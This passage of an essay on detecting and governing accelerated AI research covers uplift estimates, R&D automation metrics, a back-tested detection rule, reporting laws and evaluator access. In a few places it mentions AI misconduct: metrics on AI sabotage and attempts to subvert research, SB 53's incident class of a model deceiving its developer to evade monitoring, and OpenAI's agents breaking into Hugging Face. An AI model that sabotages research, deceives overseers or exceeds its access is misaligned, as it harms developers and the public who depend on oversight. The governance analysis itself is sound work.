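Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. A simple version uses the Cobb–Douglas form from Cotra's calculation. Let $a$ be the weight of coding in research. Researchers then keep dividing their time in the same way however fast coding becomes, so eight times as much code means that coding is eight times as fast, and

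$$\text{uplift} = 8^{a}$$

The uplift is 2.8 if coding is half of the work and 2.0 if it is a third.

A sceptic might reply that coding and other work have to go together in fixed proportions. But if each used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the useful code, because the other work would then fill the whole day. Any code beyond that would be wasted, as a reader of Kwa's post pointed out. The sceptic therefore has to argue that at least three quarters of the new code is waste.

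Code volume shows that work has changed, but it cannot show how much research has sped up until someone checks the code's quality. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less well understood, although this often does little harm in small experiments. If half of Anthropic's code were padding, the uplift in the formula would fall from 2.8 to 2.0, and if three quarters were, it would fall to 1.4.

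Outsiders have one partial substitute in Epoch AI's analysis of the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

### Surveys, trials and transcripts

Asking staff is the easiest way to estimate uplift, and they can report a change within weeks. But self-reports are unreliable, as METR's 2025 trial and Anthropic's survey of sixteen people showed. In May 2026, METR tried a more careful design that separates speed from value, because an employee may finish a task four times as fast without the team gaining much.

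Controlled trials avoid self-reports but now have the opposite bias, understating the gains from AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers would no longer do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and this bias grows as the tools improve.

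A third method uses records of people working with AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including some they might otherwise have skipped, so the productivity gain across all their work could be much lower.

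Even if a survey measured productivity gains reliably, how much they speed up overall progress would remain in dispute. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview but estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure and argues that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. If the reported gain was accurate, a doubling was close in the spring by Redwood's estimate but far off by Anthropic's.

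### The share of research done by AI

Some companies now publish how much of their work AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

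The second figure is more useful because it covers more than coding and shows how far human involvement has fallen. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work without using any human time, people can do $1/(1-s)$ times as much. A share of 26% gives a factor of 1.35, while 50% gives 2 and 90% gives 10, so an increase matters more when the share is already high. However, AI may take on many tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, which raises the share without saving anyone time.

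OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. Running time doesn't measure output, though, because several agents may work on the same problem. Very little of the agents' text concerned high-level planning, which people still did.

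### Companies' records of real tasks

Records of whether AI finishes the tasks researchers give it come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge success and sorts tasks by how long a person would need to do them. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention.

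In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses newer records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

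This is good evidence against taking a 27-hour horizon literally, although that number is an extrapolation from ECI scores. It is weaker evidence about how fast horizons are growing, because real horizons would double as often as the estimated ones even if they were always a thirtieth as long. Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October, which would count against a transition. But researchers give better agents harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while agents improve.

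Critics also object that some real tasks are impossible, and these can greatly shorten the measured horizon. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, that would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length if every task were possible. If 19% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would fall to a twentieth. A company could reduce the problem by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks, all of which somebody eventually completed.

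### Public discoveries

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counted publicly visible discoveries. Reports of security vulnerabilities rose sharply from 2025 to 2026, including in widely used software such as cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox. According to METR's summary, reprinted by Human Progress, mathematical results had also sped up somewhat, but optimisations (more efficient ways of doing a known task) had shown no dramatic change.

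Discovery counts reflect real use, whether AI works alone or helps people. They lag because someone has to build the model, use it and publish the result. A company may also keep its best discoveries private, and a jump in the count can come from more people searching. AI agents collected and analysed all of METR's data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Discovery counts are best for confirming that an acceleration has reached the outside world. For example, they could have raised doubts if companies had reported much faster progress while public discoveries stayed flat everywhere.

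### The metrics that researchers have proposed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics covering how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight is keeping up.

| Metric | What it could show | Collection so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's results on research tasks | Potential for automation | Companies and METR publish results |
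| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | A few trials, increasingly hard to run |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Strength of oversight | Companies need versions for their own systems |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Companies publish results |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Researchers have made outside estimates |
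| 6. Staff surveys | Uplift by type of work | Anthropic and METR have run some |
| 7. AI's role in major decisions | Automation and need for oversight | Companies first have to define the decisions |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | A shift from doing work to checking it | OpenAI classifies its agents' work instead |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Errors that slip past review | Companies need to label and track the work |
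| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need for oversight | Companies have described individual incidents |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | People becoming less necessary | Outsiders can estimate headcount |
| 12. How a company divides its compute | A shift towards running AI researchers | OpenAI published some figures for summer 2026 |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Companies would have to calculate it |
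| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | How much control people have given up | Companies would have to compile it |

Several of these metrics could mislead on their own. Headcount may rise until automation is nearly complete, because researchers with better tools are worth more to the company. Compute efficiency can improve because of better data or larger training runs, not only because of AI-assisted research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI's role in major decisions and the defects in its work both increased, for example, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

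In a September paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki, proposed two indicators for the onset of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. One is the extent of automation, measured, for example, by the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. The other is the pace of progress, measured, for example, by improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The researchers describe current company reporting as "incomplete and uneven" and acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the onset precisely enough to test for it.

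Their model does suggest a pattern to look for. It assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that compute is no obstacle. Under average estimates of how research effort turns into progress, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. These shrinking doubling times could serve as the description of the new regime in Page's test. The early evidence would be faint, with three doublings after ten and a half months compared with 2.3 at a constant pace. The estimates are also very uncertain, and in two of the three research fields behind them, the range includes values at which progress slows down instead.

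### A combination, tested on the past

Three measures have different faults, so they can compensate for one another: a company's pretraining loss, a capability index that includes its unreleased models, and the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The first two measure the pace of progress, but pretraining loss omits gains from reinforcement learning, and the index has a maximum score and rewards training for the test. The third measures a possible cause of faster progress but doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

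In this illustrative rule, a pace measure signals a transition when progress since a suspected break is at least 1.5 times as fast as in a fixed baseline period of at least 18 months, and remains so if the analyst leaves out any one model. The work measure signals a transition when AI's share of the research exceeds 10% and has at least doubled in six months. All three have to come from the same company.

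- If a pace measure and the work measure both signal, the company provisionally declares AI R&D acceleration.
- If only pace signals, it opens a 60-day inquiry into other causes.
- If only work signals, it raises no alarm but measures pace more often.
- If loss signals and the index does not, the inquiry adds harder tasks and limits how many tokens models may use. If the index signals and loss does not, it looks for gains from RL or training for the test.

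Applying the rule to the figures now available gives an approximate history. Epoch AI's data start in March 2022, so no one could have used the rule before autumn 2023.

| Period | Evidence | What the rule would have done | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to April 2025 | OpenAI's o1 and then o3 score far above the old trend; loss is flat | Open an inquiry by April 2025 | Correct; RL had sped up progress |
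| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 has an unusually low loss | Ignore it, since one model caused the whole signal | False signal avoided |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview jumps on Anthropic's index; Opus 4.7 does not | Wait | Too early to tell at the time |
| April to August 2026 | OpenAI's loss falls faster, then its agents outwork its staff | Open an inquiry, then declare | Undecided |
| August to September 2026 | Anthropic estimates nearly doubled progress; AI does 26% of its research | Declare | Probably correct |

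The rule gives no definite false alarm, but the OpenAI declaration might prove to be one. That declaration uses agents' running time in place of the missing work measure, and the fall in loss may have come from a backlog of human research. At Anthropic, the rule would have triggered two or three months before the November determination, assuming the company's private August estimate still held when any one model was left out.

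The data must come from one company because pairing the industry's best scores with Anthropic's share of AI-written code would have produced a false alarm in 2025, when OpenAI's gains from RL were still raising the scores and Anthropic's code share was rising for other reasons. Leaving out one model at a time delays recognition of a real jump until a second model confirms it.

This back-test makes the rule look better than it is, because its limits, like Sahm's, were easy to choose with the history already known. It also uses revised scores, as well as figures that companies kept private at the time, and no company has published the work measure for the years before 2026. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence so far, since zero false alarms in just over three years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost one a year.

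## Reporting duties, outside access and who declares a transition

The detection rule in the previous section needs figures that only AI companies hold, and in 2026 outsiders got them months late or not at all. California and the European Union already had laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Their drafters were mainly worried about accidents and misuse rather than faster research.

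In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that progress was running at just under twice the old pace. A useful test of each rule is what it would have required the company to report then, to whom, and how soon.

### What the existing rules would have required

| Rule | In force | Closest duty | Recipient and deadline | Would it have forced a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office, every three months, in confidence | Only as part of such an assessment |
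| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports | The state, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audit | An auditor, yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Report on each model's risks | European AI Office, by the model's release | Partly, for released models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | External audit | No date for finishing | No |
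| US securities law | Long-standing | Disclosure of material risks | Investors, before a share sale | Yes |

SB 53 sets short reporting deadlines only for "critical safety incidents", which do not include faster research. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, injuries after a developer loses control of one, and any catastrophe of the types the law defines. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

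A less prominent reporting duty comes closer. Every three months, a developer with revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Anthropic's August risk report had a section on automated research, so a summary could have reached the office by November. However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a company can double its pace of progress and still honestly judge that risk to be low. It can also reduce what it has to report by doing fewer assessments, or propose a different "reasonable schedule" for sending the summaries.

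Even a frank summary might not leave the office that receives it, which would strand the signal in the first section's sense. California's law lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. They are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual public report that starts in 2027 covers only incidents.

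The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer. A company that has trained one model above this threshold is bound by the law, but it does not have to report incidents involving its models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

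SB 53 has more force when a company has made its own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds, and breaking it can cost them up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to notify the state within ten days of meeting a threshold for AI-accelerated research, the state could enforce that promise. But the company could also delete the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

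New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) call it otherwise quite similar to California's law. A shorter deadline doesn't help if an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an acceleration that begins just after one audit could go unaudited for a year.

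The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, which commits them to reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. These are all lagging indicators, so the more relevant duty is to report to the European AI Office on each model's risks by the time it is released. The risks include loss of control, and the capabilities to consider include automating AI research.

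The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a narrow reading, a model that speeds up its developer's research can therefore stay outside the rules until the developer sells access to it. Pausing a release may be good for safety, but it also postpones every duty that begins with release, while the company can keep using the model internally. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written question to ministers, an MP asked about one such pause, Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its next frontier model. Chan and colleagues concluded in September that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

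The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed on the first deadlines in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to tell the government how fast its research is going.

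The first formal admission therefore came under securities law, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. Sellers must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and that requirement led to a public statement five days after METR published its assessment. But a company that raises money privately files no prospectus, and a risk factor doesn't have to include a date or measurement. Listed companies must update their risk factors in quarterly reports when they change materially, so Anthropic's future filings may act as a weak form of regular reporting.

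### Two tests of access in December 2026

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

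Byrne answered the same day in a second letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's point is a sound reply to the reason White gave for refusing. A better reason would be that sharing secrets with a committee of politicians is risky. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. As a compromise, the UK's AI Security Institute could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

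The institute's own access depends on developers' goodwill, though. In the government's reply to the MP's question about the pause, a minister cited the institute's "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and its testing of the most capable models before release. But Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The Commons science committee had also written to the AI minister that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to ask which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

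The other test went much better. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that, after a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

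This was easier than reporting an acceleration, for several reasons. Governments employ specialists who can check a mathematical weakness, and the response was clear because newer encryption standards already existed. Security researchers also have a long-standing custom of warning those affected before they publish, and a warning about encryption doesn't help a rival train a better model. In contrast, nobody in government has the job of receiving news that AI research has doubled in pace, and the best evidence of the change may reveal how the company achieved it. The case shows that companies can brief governments in confidence when they want to, but it is weaker evidence that they would volunteer news that might lead a government to slow them down.

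### Reports, notices and whistleblowers

An incident-reporting law gives people a designated place to report unusual events, which Jonathan Shanklin lacked when he wrote to NASA about his low ozone readings. But incident reports would repeat the mistake of Wuhan's market rule by leaving out events that don't fit the official definition. The ozone loss would have gone unreported because no single day of it was an incident.

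Regular reports of fixed measures suit gradual changes better. They would have shortened the nine months that outsiders waited for OpenAI's loss figures, and they would build up a long record like the one that revealed the ozone hole. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring standardised reports of this kind to both governments and independent auditors. The danger is watching an indicator that no longer matters, as Israel did in 1973. Someone therefore needs the authority to add measures, and the old ones need to continue so that the record stays comparable.

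Quarterly reports could also be too slow in the case that matters most, an intelligence explosion. If companies get a month to prepare each report, the regulator's newest figures can be four months old. In the last section's model, software quality doubles for the fifth time after about 14 months. At that point, four-month-old figures would show fewer than three doublings, so the software would be more than four times as good as the regulator's latest report showed.

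A threshold that triggers immediate notice avoids that wait. Karnofsky (2024) explains such "tripwires" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*: if a model has a given capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One of Karnofsky's six candidates is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky also proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a capability that a company could practically run. A model that fails an easier test probably lacks the capability, but passing one doesn't show that it has it. Once a model does well on the limit eval, no practical test can rule the capability out, so the company should assume the model may well have it. Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had stopped being informative by February 2026, and a limit eval prepared in advance would have been a better fallback than a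 survey of 16 employees.

Tripwires address the failure of 1976, when officials had not agreed what evidence would change their plan. But a single sharp threshold would recreate the all-or-nothing choice that divided WHO's emergency committee. One remedy is to require the company to give notice when it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that it has crossed the threshold. A fairly low probability makes sense because sending a notice is a very small burden. Anthropic wrote in its private report that it was plausible that the true factor exceeded two, so this rule would probably have produced a notice in August, about three months before the determination.

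Whistleblower channels are meant for people in the position of V in Israel's Unit 8200, whose warnings stalled at division level. In California, SB 53 protects employees who work on risk when they report that their company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These channels would get a warning past an obstructive superior, but V's reports did reach other officers, who didn't believe them.

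The protection is also poorly suited to an acceleration, because someone who knows only that research has doubled in speed can't easily point to a specific danger. If the law required companies to report figures regularly, a false figure would be a violation, and an employee who exposed it would be protected. SB 53 currently relies heavily on whistleblowers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier version of the bill.

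### Evaluators inside companies and confidential government access

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see unreleased models and ask follow-up questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some companies to host such evaluators. They cite two US regulators as precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. Embedded evaluators would address the kind of structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA.

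METR has shown that companies will accept a version of this. Its assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about 55 working days, while the EU's code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before a release. Earlier in 2026, METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Access to several companies is especially useful because an evaluator can tell whether a change happened at one company or across the industry. Observers still disagree about which was true of the 2024 trend break.

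The main weakness is that an evaluator can see a problem without having the power to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank on file when it collapsed. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also come to share its assumptions, as the IMF's staff came to share the financial industry's. Anthropic could also redact METR's evidence, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. The auditors under the White House Accord could be less independent than METR, because the companies hire them, while METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. An auditor who checks only safety controls might also never ask how fast research is going.

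Direct government access is the less transparent option. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of 2 June led to a broader voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged President Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026).

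Confidential access can work quickly. In 1949, the US Air Force had its evidence of the Soviet bomb checked within weeks of the test. But secrecy can also keep information from people inside government who need it. The CIA's estimates office kept to its forecast after the agency's director knew that radioactivity had been detected. A testing centre that learned of an acceleration would need a standing instruction about whom to tell, including the officials who write forecasts and budgets based on the old trend.

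### Objections to wider reporting

Trade secrets are the most serious objection, because METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what it could publish. A partial answer is to give the public the results while evaluators check the evidence behind them. A rival who learns that progress is 1.9 times as fast as in a fixed earlier period learns little about how to match it. SB 53 already has a sensible rule for published documents. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the original for five years.

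The risk of leaks grows with the number of readers. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking, ten readers would give a 10% chance of a leak and a hundred would give 63%. That supports a small group who read the evidence at the companies' offices and keep no copies. It doesn't support excluding outside readers, since the companies already trust many of their own employees with the same material.

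Companies could also game the figures they report, particularly if a bad figure brought restrictions, as Jared Kaplan warned about limits on pretraining loss. They would be less tempted to cheat if the first consequence of a report were mild, such as extra questions from an evaluator, and if evaluators could recalculate the figures from raw data. Some temptation would remain, because companies would know that restrictions might follow later.

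Too many notices could lead officials to ignore them, a risk that China's broad criteria for unexplained pneumonia also created. But there are few frontier developers, and quarterly reports from the six companies in the accord would total 24 a year. A few dozen extra notices would still be manageable if each led only to a closer look, as the US Air Force's false alerts did.

A more practical worry is that nobody will understand the reports. California sends them to an office that mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, so keeping a similar team at each of the six companies would take about 15 people. A government could afford to pay them, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Smaller states could share one team, but this would require changing the rules that now keep California's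 summaries within a single office.

### Who should declare a transition?

AI companies are the first to know about a capability jump, but mixed incentives make declarations by Anthropic, for example, hard to interpret. Governments have the authority to act, but ministers may prefer a convenient answer. An expert panel is the obvious alternative, though such panels have a mixed record. The committee that dates American recessions took a year to recognise the one that began in December 2007, and WHO's emergency committee could not agree at its first meetings on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. But the panel that reviewed the evidence of the Soviet bomb endorsed the finding within a day of receiving the technical report.

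That panel had an easier question, the full evidence, and no need to decide how the president should respond. One proposal for AI would instead tie a panel's judgement directly to a policy response. A group of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun, and the United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention. This would give politicians a fixed date to act, even if the change itself was gradual. But panel members who knew that their vote would trigger a pause would probably wait until they were nearly certain, and companies would lobby them to wait longer. Governments might also put off dealing with gradual harms while they waited for a declaration that never came.

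It seems better to separate declaring a transition from deciding how to respond. After a company or an evaluator gives notice, the panel could have two weeks to publish a probability that a capability transition has begun and state what evidence would make it withdraw or strengthen that judgement. Each member would write down a probability before the discussion. The CDC's advisers never shared such figures in 1976, and officials heard only of a "strong possibility". Governments could decide in advance which steps to take if the panel's probability reached 25%, 50% or 90%.

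Choosing members would be difficult because many leading experts have ties to AI companies. Even the paper by Chan and colleagues that calls for outside supervision has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The 1949 panel handled a similar problem reasonably well by using experts from outside the detection network.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) doubts that governments should wait for any declaration. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI. Some developments that could remove that ability, such as better training algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett's full plan for restraint, which includes moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, is too costly to adopt on suspicion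 alone. But the argument against waiting is convincing for cheap preparations that get harder with time. For example, governments can start tracking new AI chips without a panel's verdict, and this is fairly easy while a few factories make nearly all of them.
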